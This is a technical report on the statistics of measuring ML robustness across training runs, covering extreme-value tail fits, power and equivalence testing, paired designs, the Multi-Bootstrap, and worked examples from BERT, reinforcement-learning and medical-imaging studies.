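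### Fitting only the tail

Extreme-value theory avoids assuming a shape for the whole distribution and models only the worst scores. If the tail is smooth, the amounts by which scores fall below a low threshold roughly follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The share of these shortfalls larger than y is

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets their scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If 10% of runs fall below the threshold, the 1% quantile lies (β/ξ)(10^ξ − 1) below it. The formula can also extrapolate to failures rarer than any in the sample.

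ξ is hard to estimate. With k shortfalls, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k. A hundred runs provide ten shortfalls, so if ξ is near 0, the standard error is about 0.3. Raising ξ from one standard error below 0 to one above moves the estimated 0.1% quantile from 2.5β below the threshold to 9.9β below it. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 1,000 runs, but 299 runs are likely to include at least one from the worst 1%, whatever the shape of the tail.

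The fit also fails when bad runs form a cluster. Suppose the bad cluster from the invented population contains only 2% of runs, so the true 1% quantile is 45%. A tester trains 100 models and fits the distribution to the ten lowest scores by matching their mean and variance. The sample has a 13% chance of including no bad runs, in which case the fit puts the 1% quantile near 80%. If the sample includes two bad runs, which is the expected number, eight of the ten lowest scores are just below 82% and two are near 45%. The fitted distribution has a smooth tail across that gap, so its 1% quantile falls in the low 60s, where there are no runs.

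### When a tail estimate is worth its price

A hospital that will use one trained model doesn't need to know how often the training procedure produces a bad one, provided it can run a good stress test on the model it will use. If 10% of runs fail and the test catches them, the developer needs to train about 1.1 models on average to get one that passes.

Rare bad runs matter when a developer won't fully test each new model. Suppose a developer retrains a classifier every week and checks it only on in-distribution data before releasing it. If 2% of runs fail under shift, the chance of at least one bad release in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or 65%.

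To be 95% confident in advance that the chance of any bad release in a year is below 10%, the developer would need 1,479 training runs without a failure, or about 28 for every planned release. Stress testing every release is better unless one test costs more than 28 training runs. Weekly retraining also adds new data, so last year's failure rate may no longer apply.

If some rate of bad releases is tolerable, a weaker guarantee can be worth the cost of the runs. In a hypothetical case, a stress test costs $2,000 and a bad release does $100,000 of damage, so testing each release is worthwhile only if the failure rate is above 2%. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes 149 runs without a failure, which cost $74,500 at $500 each. Skipping a test saves at most $2,000, so it takes at least 38 releases to recover the cost of the runs.

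That calculation uses an upper limit as if it were the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that doing this to be conservative may backfire. For instance, a procedure with no failures in five runs has an upper limit of 45%, while one with 20 failures in 100 runs has an upper limit of about 28%. A developer who compared upper limits would choose the second, which is known to fail about a fifth of the time.

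The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the results. The choice of prior matters a lot when there are no failures. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the expected failure rate after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2), which drops below 2% after 49 runs. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice when there is no prior information, gives 0.5/(n + 1), which drops below 2% after 25 runs. Because such priors can give different answers, the paper argues for using whatever real information is available. For example, a developer might know how often earlier versions failed on the same stress test. Failure rates from a different stress test would be a weak guide, given how much the results varied even between parts of HANS.

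A check that takes little compute on each new model might also reduce the need for a tail estimate. Juneja and colleagues identified their BERT clusters from loss on ordinary MNLI examples, without using HANS. They suggest that the connections between models early in training may predict which shortcut a model will end up using. A developer could mix the weights of each retrained model with those of a model that has passed the stress test, and run the full tests on the new model if the mixtures have higher loss than either original. The clusters explained only part of the low HANS scores, so this check would miss some bad runs. The developer would also first need to confirm that these increases in loss track failures on the task in question.

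## Comparing the robustness of two training methods

Suppose the training procedure in the invented tumor example from the start of this report has a true mean of 73% at the new hospital, a rival procedure has a true mean of 76%, and both have a spread of 7.1 points. If a developer trains only a few models with each, the better procedure could easily score lower. Detecting the 3-point gap reliably takes about 89 runs per procedure.

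### False positives, false negatives and power

A false positive is a conclusion that two methods differ when their true means are equal. A false negative is a failure to detect a difference that exists. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists, or one minus the false-negative rate.

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equal. Researchers usually declare a difference when p is below 0.05, which should limit false positives to 5% of comparisons between equal methods. They usually aim for 80% power.

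To find the number of runs, let each method have n runs and a spread of σ, and let δ be the true gap. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). It is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So

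δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n),

and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7(σ/δ)².

This calculation assumes that σ is known. Estimating it from the same runs adds about one run per method, for a total of 17 runs per method to detect a gap of one standard deviation and 64 to detect a gap of half a standard deviation. If the two methods have different variances, σ² is their average.

| Runs per method | Gap detected 80% of the time, in standard deviations | The same gap at Camelyon17's spread of 6.4 points |
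|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 36 points |
| 3 | 3.1 | 20 points |
| 5 | 2.0 | 13 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 8.5 points |
| 20 | 0.91 | 5.8 points |
| 50 | 0.57 | 3.6 points |

For a gap of four standard deviations, the formula gives a single run per method. But one run gives no estimate of the spread, so the comparison can't be tested. The one-seed entries in the speech study's budget have this problem. With two runs per method, a t-test would detect the gap only 56% of the time.

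The δ in the formula should be the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Some researchers use the gap they have just observed, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this is circular, because a small observed gap always produces low reported power and a large one always produces high power. Colas and colleagues did something similar in a worked example from 2018. Five runs each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms gave a gap of 1,382 in reward (p = 0.10), and they calculated that ten runs of each would be enough to detect a gap of that size. Their figures correspond to a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would need about 13 runs of each.

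### Four tests on the same ten scores

Suppose five models trained with procedure A score 64, 70, 72, 76 and 83% at the new hospital, and five trained with procedure B score 75, 78, 81, 82 and 84%. The averages are 73% and 80%, and the standard deviations are 7.1 and 3.5 percentage points.

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming equal variances. It divides the gap between the means by the gap's standard error, which here is √(50/5 + 12.5/5), or 3.54 points, so t = 7/3.54 = 1.98. The degrees of freedom depend on both variances and come to 5.9, compared with 8 if the observed variances were equal. This gives p = 0.10 and a 95% confidence interval for the gap of −1.7 to 15.7 points. The test assumes that the runs are independent and that their averages roughly follow a normal distribution.

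A permutation test assumes that if the two methods were identical, any five of the ten scores could equally well have come from A. There are 252 ways to choose five scores out of ten, and 26 of them produce a gap of at least 7 points in either direction, so p = 26/252 = 0.10. The test doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, but its null hypothesis is that the two methods have the same distribution of scores, which is stricter than having the same mean.

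The Mann-Whitney rank test uses only the order of the scores. In general, it tests whether a run of B is more likely than not to beat a run of A. Here, B's run beats A's in 20 of the 25 possible pairings, which gives p = 0.15. Researchers often call the test a comparison of medians, which is correct only if the two distributions have the same shape and spread.

The percentile bootstrap resamples each set of five scores and gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 points for the gap. It is the only one of the four that would indicate a difference. Its interval is too narrow because resampled averages vary less than averages from new sets of five runs, and because it doesn't account for how imprecisely five runs estimate the spread.

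### Three, five and ten runs

With three runs per method, a permutation test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and the most extreme division and its mirror image both count, so the smallest possible value is 2/20. Even if one method scored near 90% on all three runs and the other scored near 10%, the p-value would still be 0.10. The limit falls to 0.029 with four runs per method and 0.008 with five. The rank test has the same limits.

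*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports simulations of all these tests. The table shows its power figures for bell-shaped score distributions with equal spreads, and approximate false-positive rates for the bootstrap under the same conditions.

| Runs per method | Welch, gap of 1 standard deviation | Welch, gap of 2 | Rank test, gap of 1 | Rank test, gap of 2 | Bootstrap false positives |
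|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 27% | 77% | 21% | 68% | 12% |
| 10 | 55% | 99% | 51% | 98% | 8% |

In their 2018 guide, Colas and colleagues recommended Welch's t-test over the bootstrap, a significance level below 0.05, and more runs than the power formula gives. In 2019 they also advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs or a permutation test with fewer than 10. Welch's test was the most robust, but its false-positive rate still reached about 10% when one method's scores were skewed, so they suggested a significance level of 0.01 in doubtful cases.

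Some of this advice needs qualifying. The figure of about 100 runs for detecting a gap of half a standard deviation comes from simulations of only 50 runs (69% power) and 100 runs (94%), and the right figure is 64. The warning about permutation tests seems to come from how the simulation code handled ties. The code reported significant differences with two or three runs per method, which cannot happen if the test counts the observed division of the scores among the extreme ones. When the two methods have identical score distributions, a correctly calculated permutation test controls the false positive rate at any sample size, but with three runs per method it cannot find a significant difference.

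Their warning about the rank test matters more under distribution shift. When one method's scores were skewed and the other's symmetric, the test often reported a difference between methods with equal medians, and did so more often with more runs. It was probably detecting a real difference, since one method can score higher in more than half of the pairings even when the medians are equal. When both methods' scores had the same skewed shape, the rank test detected a shift of half a standard deviation with 50 runs 96% of the time, against 72% for Welch's test, although the simulation shifted medians for the rank test and means for Welch's.

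Newer work mostly supports Welch's test as a default. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends it over the equal-variance t-test for small independent samples, but treats the 2018 error rates as a warning from one study, not proof that one test is always best. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared tests for paired scores and found that the paired t-test and Wilcoxon's signed-rank test controlled false positives and kept good power. Of the resampling methods, only the permutation test and a smoothed bootstrap did both. The samples were test questions, not training runs, so this evidence is indirect.

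Even a suitable test can miss a real difference when there are too few runs. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), which compares methods for making agents robust, used a rank test with five seeds per method and found no significant difference in one noisy environment. With fifteen seeds, the difference from every baseline was significant (p < 0.002). The paper's simulation suggests that if the baselines' worst cases were 1.5 times as bad, the test would detect this 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These figures may be slightly high, because the simulation resampled the original five seeds and so probably understated the spread.

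### Showing that two methods are equally robust

A nonsignificant difference between two small groups of runs doesn't show that the methods are equally good. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes a test that assumes the methods differ unless there is evidence that they are equivalent. The tester chooses a margin δ below which a difference would not matter, and declares the methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for the gap lies between −δ and δ. If the true gap is zero, 80% power requires about 17(σ/δ)² runs per method, plus one or two for small samples, where σ is the standard deviation across runs.

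One example compares two ways of training a network to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. With two runs each, the methods averaged 0.702 and 0.708, and the interval for the gap was −0.032 to 0.043, too wide to establish equivalence within the chosen margin of 0.01. Even if the methods were identical, two runs per method had an estimated 3% chance of establishing equivalence. The estimated requirement is 12 runs per method if the methods are identical, or about 42 if the true gap equals the observed one. Because these calculations rely on a spread estimated from four runs, the 12 could be anything from 4 to about 430.

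Knopov and Shvai also checked the formula on 1,000 real training runs of a small image classifier, including a tail of bad runs. Where the formula gave 12 runs, the actual power was 79%. They advise against relying on it below five runs. When they chose the sample size from a five-run pilot of each method, power fell to 60% or 66%, depending on the margin. Planning with Browne's 80% upper limit for the spread raised power to 78% or 80%, but increased the average total from 77 to 121 runs for the tighter margin.

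On some tasks, showing that two methods are equivalent takes an impractical number of runs. Accuracy on RTE, a small language-inference task, had a spread of 6.1 points across 25 BERT models. With that much variation, it would take 636 runs per method to show that two methods are within one point of each other, and 27 to show that they are within five.

### When pairing helps

In a paired design, each run of one method has a partner from the other method that shares something with it, such as a pretrained checkpoint. The test then uses only the differences within pairs. If the scores within a pair have a correlation of ρ, each difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs needed is about

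15.7(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)², plus two.

For a gap of half a standard deviation, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the requirement from 64 runs per method to 34, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 9.

If the correlation is zero, pairing slightly increases the number of runs needed to detect a gap of one standard deviation, from 17 per method to 18. The disadvantage is greater in very small samples. With three runs per method, pairing leaves two degrees of freedom instead of four, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.78 to 4.30. At that sample size, the correlation has to be about 0.6 before pairing makes the interval narrower.

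A shared checkpoint is a good candidate for pairing, since Yang and Park found that pretraining accounted for most of the variation in their stress test. Sharing a checkpoint helps only if a checkpoint that suits one method also tends to suit the other, and the same is true of shared training data.

Runs of two different network designs may share no randomness even if they use the same seed number. A larger network uses more random numbers for its starting weights, so its weights don't correspond to the smaller network's. If the program uses the same random sequence to shuffle the data, the data orders differ too. Even runs that share a data order can diverge, because training amplifies small differences. In Knopov and Shvai's example, the two methods' scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.878 when the runs shared a seed and 0.876 when they didn't, so the high correlation came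 from differences between the images and almost none of it from the shared seed. Pairing seeds also appeared to bring no benefit in Reveron-Fonseca's work.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt, and argue that pairing starting weights across different designs does no harm even if it doesn't help much. This advice is reasonable with 30 runs but not with three. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends training the baseline and its variant on the same seeds and data splits, and describes its permutation test as "deliberately conservative" with three seeds. A two-sided permutation test on three pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.25, because there are only eight ways to flip the signs of three differences. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

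### Is one method more consistent?

Two methods may have the same average accuracy at a new hospital while one varies much more between runs. The standard F-test for this divides one observed variance by the other. If r is the true ratio of the two standard deviations, 80% power takes about

n ≈ 2 + 7.85/(ln r)²

runs per method. That is about 18 runs to detect a doubled spread and 50 to detect a 1.5-fold one. With five runs per method, one observed spread must be 3.1 times the other to be significant, and with ten runs it must be twice as large. In Knopov and Shvai's example, one method's spread was three times the other's, but with two runs each the p-value was about 0.4.

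The F-test relies heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. The 1,000 image classifiers' scores had an excess kurtosis of 5.4, against 0 for a bell curve. If two methods both had that distribution, an F-test with a moderately large sample would wrongly report a difference in spread about 31% of the time. A test that allowed for such heavy tails would need about 60 runs to detect a doubled spread. The Brown-Forsythe test is safer because it compares how far scores typically lie from their own method's median.

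If the extra variation comes from a few failed runs, comparing failure rates is more informative, but distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 30% one still takes about 60 runs per method.

### Testing many shifts

Developers often test robustness on many shifts at once. Suppose a developer compares two equally good methods on 15 stress tests, one for each kind of image damage. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

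The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 15 tests, each has to reach p < 0.0033. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% even though all 15 tests use the same models. Detecting a gap of one standard deviation then takes about 31 runs per method instead of 17. Five runs per method would be too few for a permutation or rank test to reach this threshold, since the lowest possible p-value is 0.008.

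Holm's method has the same guarantee and never detects fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is needed depends on the claim. A developer who claims that a new method helps against at least one of 15 kinds of damage has had 15 chances of a false positive and must correct for them. A claim that the method helps against all 15 requires no correction, but every test must be significant at 5%. That is harder to establish, because even five independent tests with 80% power each would all succeed only 33% of the time. The simplest solution is to choose one measure in advance, such as average accuracy across all the shifts, and test only that.

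The number of pairwise comparisons also grows with the number of methods, reaching 45 for ten methods. Bouthillier and colleagues note that in competitions with hundreds of entrants, the choice of winner is always somewhat arbitrary.

### How often one method beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating P(A > B), the probability that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B, instead of comparing means. They would call A better if the 95% interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The first condition makes the result statistically significant, and the second is meant to exclude differences too small to matter. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations between their means.

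They calculate that it takes 29 runs per method to detect a 0.75 probability that a run of A beats a run of B, assuming a one-sided test with 95% power. By the same formula, a two-sided test with 80% power would need 21, close to the 19 that a t-test needs for the equivalent gap. The formula also assumes that the tester compares every run of A with every run of B. Their procedure compares each run with only one partner, which wastes information. If the partners have nothing in common, 29 pairs give about 83% power instead of 95%.

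They simulated three decision rules, using spreads measured on their five tasks.

| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run per method, gap above a fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs per method, gap above the same threshold | below 5% | about 90% |
| P(A > B), 50 runs per method | about 5% | about 30% |

The 90% reflects the fixed threshold, not a weakness of averaging. The threshold was two standard deviations, chosen to match typical published improvements, so the second rule misses a real gap of one standard deviation however precisely the runs measure it. A t-test on the same 50 runs would detect such a gap more than 99% of the time. The simulation is good evidence against fixed thresholds, but it doesn't show that P(A > B) is better than a t-test.

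The two measures can also rank the methods differently. Suppose one in five runs of method A fails, as in the earlier example, giving an average of 74%, and every run of method B scores about 80%. A beats B 80% of the time, which passes the 0.75 threshold, even though A's average is lower. A hospital that will receive one model without testing it should prefer B.

### Two groups of five from one algorithm

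Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that small samples can mislead. They trained ten agents on a simulated running task with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average reward over training. The curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the paper reports t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 for an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution".

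Such a small p-value could arise if the test treated the points along each training curve as independent observations. A run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next, so 100 points from one run contain much less information than 100 separate runs. If points from the same run had a correlation of 0.5, such a test would find a significant difference between identical methods nearly 80% of the time.

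But the reported numbers don't fit that explanation. If hundreds of points were treated as independent, t = −9.09 would give a p-value below one in a trillion. A single test on ten final scores would give about 0.00002, which doesn't match the reported value either. Elsewhere, Henderson and colleagues report t = 1.03 with p = 0.334, which is the correct p-value for comparing five runs with five others. The word "average" suggests that they ran a separate test at each point in training and averaged the t-values and p-values, but the paper doesn't explain the calculation.

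Whatever the method, the p-value of 0.0016 cannot be the probability that a random division would separate these runs so clearly. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most extreme division has a probability of 1/126, or 0.8%. The paper also repeated the exercise with two algorithms on two tasks, and across four such comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 19%. The example shows convincingly that averages of five runs can mislead, but we can learn little from its p-value about how often they do.

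A tester can avoid the problem by reducing each curve to a single number, such as the final score, before running any test. Colas and colleagues instead suggest comparing the curves at each of the last 100 evaluations, testing at the 2.5% level, and requiring a significant difference at more than 50 of them. This keeps the overall false-positive rate below 5%, even though the evaluations are correlated.

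### Unresolved after 1,000 simulations

Some comparisons remain undecided even with a very large number of runs. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) compared five methods for detecting images from classes that a network has never seen. Each simulation randomly divided a dataset's classes into known and unknown, trained a network on the known ones, and measured how well a detector separated the two groups. The paper used 1,000 simulations for each detector on each dataset, while earlier studies typically averaged five or fewer.

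They then repeatedly drew five results per detector and recorded which detector had the best average. Three of the five detectors had a substantial chance of ranking first. On one dataset and measure, every detector, including the simple baseline, ranked first more than 15% of the time.

Within five simulations, Welch's t-test found a significant difference between the detectors in only six pairs, and several pairs still showed none after 1,000. Some of the six may be false positives, because counting stopped at the first significant result, which makes false positives more likely.

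If a comparison is still unresolved after 1,000 simulations, any difference between the detectors is probably too small to matter. With that many simulations, the test has 80% power to detect a gap of 0.125 standard deviations, at which the better detector would win about 54% of single comparisons. An equivalence test could confirm that the difference is negligible.

A paired design might also have resolved some of these comparisons much sooner. All five detectors can share a trained network, so a tester can apply them to the same network and division of classes and compare the results within each simulation. Unlike Welch's test, pairing removes the variation that arises because some divisions are harder than others for every detector.

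## Tests that count both runs and test examples

A t-test on run scores treats the test set as fixed. If one procedure beats another on 60 stress-test sentences, the t-test can show that the gap is probably not due to lucky runs, but a different 60 sentences might still reverse it. To support a claim about how procedures behave on new examples, researchers need a test that accounts for the choice of both runs and examples.

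### What each bootstrap keeps fixed

A bootstrap over test examples resamples the examples and keeps the trained models fixed. It estimates how much these models' scores would change on other examples from the same source, which is what a hospital buying one classifier needs to know. A bootstrap over runs resamples the runs and keeps the test set fixed, so it supports a claim about the training procedure, but only on that test set.

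A test that accounts only for variation among test examples can be badly misleading. Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons of two equally good methods whose runs had a spread of 0.01 in AUROC, testing every run on the same 4,000 images. When they resampled only the images, the 95% intervals contained the true difference of zero about 53% of the time. Raising the number of runs from 2 to 12 didn't help, because the intervals narrowed as the averages became more accurate.

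A test that counts both runs and test examples can also require more runs than a claim needs. On SST-2, a film-review task with 872 test examples, all 25 of the BERT models that Knopov and Shvai examined got the same 82% of examples right. Including the noise from drawing new examples would raise the requirement for their equivalence test from 5 runs per method to 20. For a claim about that benchmark alone, 5 is the right number because the test examples are fixed.

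### Resampling runs and examples together

Sellam and colleagues released the 25 models as the MultiBERTs, after pretraining BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 specialized chips. McCoy and colleagues had suspected that repeating the pretraining would make their HANS results differ even more, and results from the MultiBERTs support this. On HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy gave the same answer 88.3% of the time, compared with 81.9% for two models fine-tuned from different copies. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the figures were 93.6% and 90.1%.

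To analyze such collections, Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap. It starts from a table of results with a row for each run and a column for each test example:

1. Draw as many runs as the table has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of examples as the test set has, also with replacement, and use this one draw for every selected run.
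3. Score each selected run on the drawn examples and average the scores.
4. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the averages gives a confidence interval.

Here is an invented table with three runs and four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| Run B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Run C | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |

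The average score is 67%. Suppose one resample contains runs B, B and C and images 1, 2, 4 and 4. Run B scores 50% on those images and run C scores 75%, so the new average is 58%.

All selected runs share one draw of images because the real runs shared one test set. If each run had its own draw, easy and hard draws would partly cancel out, and the interval would be too narrow.

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends bootstrapping the test data separately for each seed, then pooling all the scores into one interval. This interval gives a range for a single run's score, whereas the Multi-Bootstrap's interval is for the training procedure's mean score.

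### Paired, unpaired and fixed-baseline comparisons

In a paired comparison, each resample uses the same pretrained checkpoints and examples for both methods and records the difference between their averages. The share of resamples in which the new method does worse is the p-value for the hypothesis that it brings no improvement.

Sellam and colleagues used this design to compare five checkpoints pretrained for two million steps with five pretrained for one million. With longer pretraining, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on MNLI (p < 0.001) and by 1.1 points on RTE, which has a much smaller test set (p = 0.14). The MNLI p-value may overstate the evidence. If all five checkpoints improve, no resample of them can show a decline, but a one-sided permutation test on five pairs cannot give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03.

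An unpaired comparison draws each method's runs separately but uses the same examples for both. It suits methods that cannot share a checkpoint, such as two different network designs. It assumes the two methods' run-to-run errors are unrelated.

When the baseline is a single trained model, such as the original BERT, the tester resamples the new method's runs and the test examples but keeps the baseline fixed. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the MultiBERTs beat the original BERT by 1.9 to 2.9 points. Sellam and colleagues wanted to know whether their procedure was better than the original one, but this result only shows that their models beat one model the original procedure produced.

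Many experiments also fine-tune each pretrained model several times. The Multi-Bootstrap averages the fine-tuning runs for each pretrained model and resamples only the pretrained models, because runs that share a checkpoint are not independent. This still accounts for fine-tuning variation, since the averages contain some of it. Knopov and Shvai estimated that the pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance on SST-2 and MNLI among 125 fine-tuned MultiBERTs, five per checkpoint. At that share, the 125 models estimate the mean as precisely as about 50 independent runs would.

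### When the intervals are too narrow or too wide

Sellam and colleagues proved that the Multi-Bootstrap gives the right distribution of errors as the numbers of runs and examples both grow without limit. In practice, the number of runs is rarely large, even when the test set is. Resampling K runs captures, on average, only (K − 1)/K of the variance that comes from runs, so it understates that variance by 4% with 25 runs and by half with two.

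In a simulation by Knopov and Shvai, 95% intervals made by resampling both runs and images contained the true value 84% of the time with two runs per method and 94 to 95% of the time with five to eight. When different runs' scores for the same image were more strongly correlated, coverage fell to 73% with two runs and 90% with five. For three runs or fewer, they recommend Welch's interval on the run scores instead, even though its conclusions apply only to the test set used.

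The intervals can also be too wide. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyzed the same scheme for data such as film ratings, where the rows are customers and the columns are films. Some variation is specific to a combination of row and column, as when one run fails on one image. The bootstrap counts this variation about three times, through the rows, through the columns and through both together. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that with three crossed factors, such as runs, questions and prompt wordings, the estimated variance can be about seven times too high.

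This matters most for stable procedures, whose runs are equally accurate but fail on different examples. When Knopov and Shvai reduced the spread between runs to 0.002, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 98 to 100% of the time, so the test would miss some real differences. One could subtract the excess variance, but Owen notes that the result may be negative, and cites McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap is exact for this kind of data.

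### Gender bias in 25 pretrained models

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their test set, Winogender, has 720 sentences built from templates about 60 occupations. They measured each system's bias much as D'Amour and colleagues had, by correlating its preference for male or female pronouns in each occupation with US employment statistics.

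Five pronoun classifiers were trained on top of each of the 25 pretrained models. Accuracy was similar across pretraining seeds, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Most of the variation in bias correlation came from pretraining. The pretrained models' average correlations had a spread of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the averages of randomly chosen groups of five classifiers. In a follow-up with 25 more classifiers per model, one pretrained model averaged 0.37 and another 0.57.

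To reduce the bias, they continued pretraining each model for 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave p = 0.001. That drop of 0.16 is smaller than the 0.20 gap between the two untreated models in the follow-up, so a comparison of one untreated model with one treated model from a different pretraining run could easily have missed the effect.

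They then pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. Bias was lower still, at 0.19, but the result of this unpaired comparison depends on what the bootstrap resamples:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

When the test accounts only for variation across runs, the evidence that pretraining from scratch helps looks strong, but it applies only to these 60 occupations. The improvement is no longer significant when the test also accounts for variation across test examples.

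The p-values can also be used to decide whether a larger experiment should add runs or occupations. If the errors are normally distributed, the choice of runs contributes a standard error of about 0.027 to the difference, and the choice of occupations about 0.041. Even with unlimited pretraining runs, a difference of this size would have a p-value near 0.05. Adding occupations would reduce the error more than adding runs, and writing new sentences is far easier than pretraining BERT again. The two errors together should give a p-value of about 0.10. The reported 0.132 is a little higher, possibly because of the multiple counting that Owen described.

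### Why a larger test set leaves an error floor

Medical-imaging researchers usually compare methods on a test set without repeating the training. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed papers from a leading 2023 conference and calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first, given the reported scores. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers on classification and 53% of those on segmentation, the outlining of organs or tumors in scans. The typical reported gain was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

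Papers rarely report how often two methods succeed on the same images, so for those calculations Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate this from other datasets. They also accounted only for test-set noise, so their figures apply only to the particular trained models in each paper.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added variation between runs. For segmentation, the squared standard error of the gap between methods A and B becomes

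(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here s_A and s_B measure how much each method's score varies between images, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, n is the number of images, and δ_A and δ_B are the spreads between runs. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the other two don't depend on n. Averaging k runs of each method divides those two terms by k.

If both spreads equal δ, an observed gap of g on an unlimited test set has a false-claim probability of

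Φ(−(g/δ) × √(k/2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For a 1-point gap, a 1-point spread and one run per method, this is Φ(−0.71), or 24%. The table uses the formula and the values that Sanchez and colleagues chose for segmentation, with a gap of 0.01 in the Dice score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1).

| Test images | Test-set noise only | 1 run per method | 5 runs per method | 10 runs per method |
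|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 31% | 34% | 32% | 32% |
| 620 | 6% | 26% | 13% | 10% |
| 6,200 | below 0.1% | 24% | 7% | 2% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 24% | 6% | 1% |

At the typical 62 images, extra runs hardly help because most of the noise comes from the test set. Averaging runs would also remove a little of that noise, but the table doesn't include this effect. At 6,200 images, nearly all the remaining error comes from variation between runs. Bringing the floor below 5% takes six runs per method.

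The 24% depends heavily on the assumed spread. Sanchez and colleagues describe their work as a simulation and took the 1-point spread from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, where spreads ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. The floor for a 1-point gap would be 0.02% with the smallest of those spreads and 38% with the largest. The researchers expect less variation on larger test sets, which is reasonable because spreads measured on so few cases include some test-set noise. Their formula treats the whole spread as a permanent difference between runs, so it probably overstates the floor.

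The spread between runs may be much larger under distribution shift. With the 6.4-point spread seen in Camelyon17, a comparison of two single runs would need a gap of about 15 points to reduce the probability of a false claim to 5%, no matter how many images came from the new hospital.

### Three hospitals are a sample of three

Testing at only a few hospitals can also limit how narrow a confidence interval gets, however many images and runs are used. Suppose a procedure averages 70, 75 and 80% at three hospitals, with so many images and runs that each figure is almost exact. The mean is 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between hospitals. If the three are a random sample of hospitals, the 95% interval for the average over all hospitals is 75 ± 12.4 points. Ten thousand more images from each hospital would leave the interval unchanged, but testing at ten hospitals with the same standard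 deviation would narrow it to ± 3.6 points.

Predicting the score at one further hospital is even harder, and the same calculation gives a range of 75 ± 25. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026), a study of three sites, used a more cautious rule for such predictions, with one degree of freedom instead of two. That rule would give 75 ± 73 here, so the scores at the three hospitals would be almost no help in predicting the score at a fourth.

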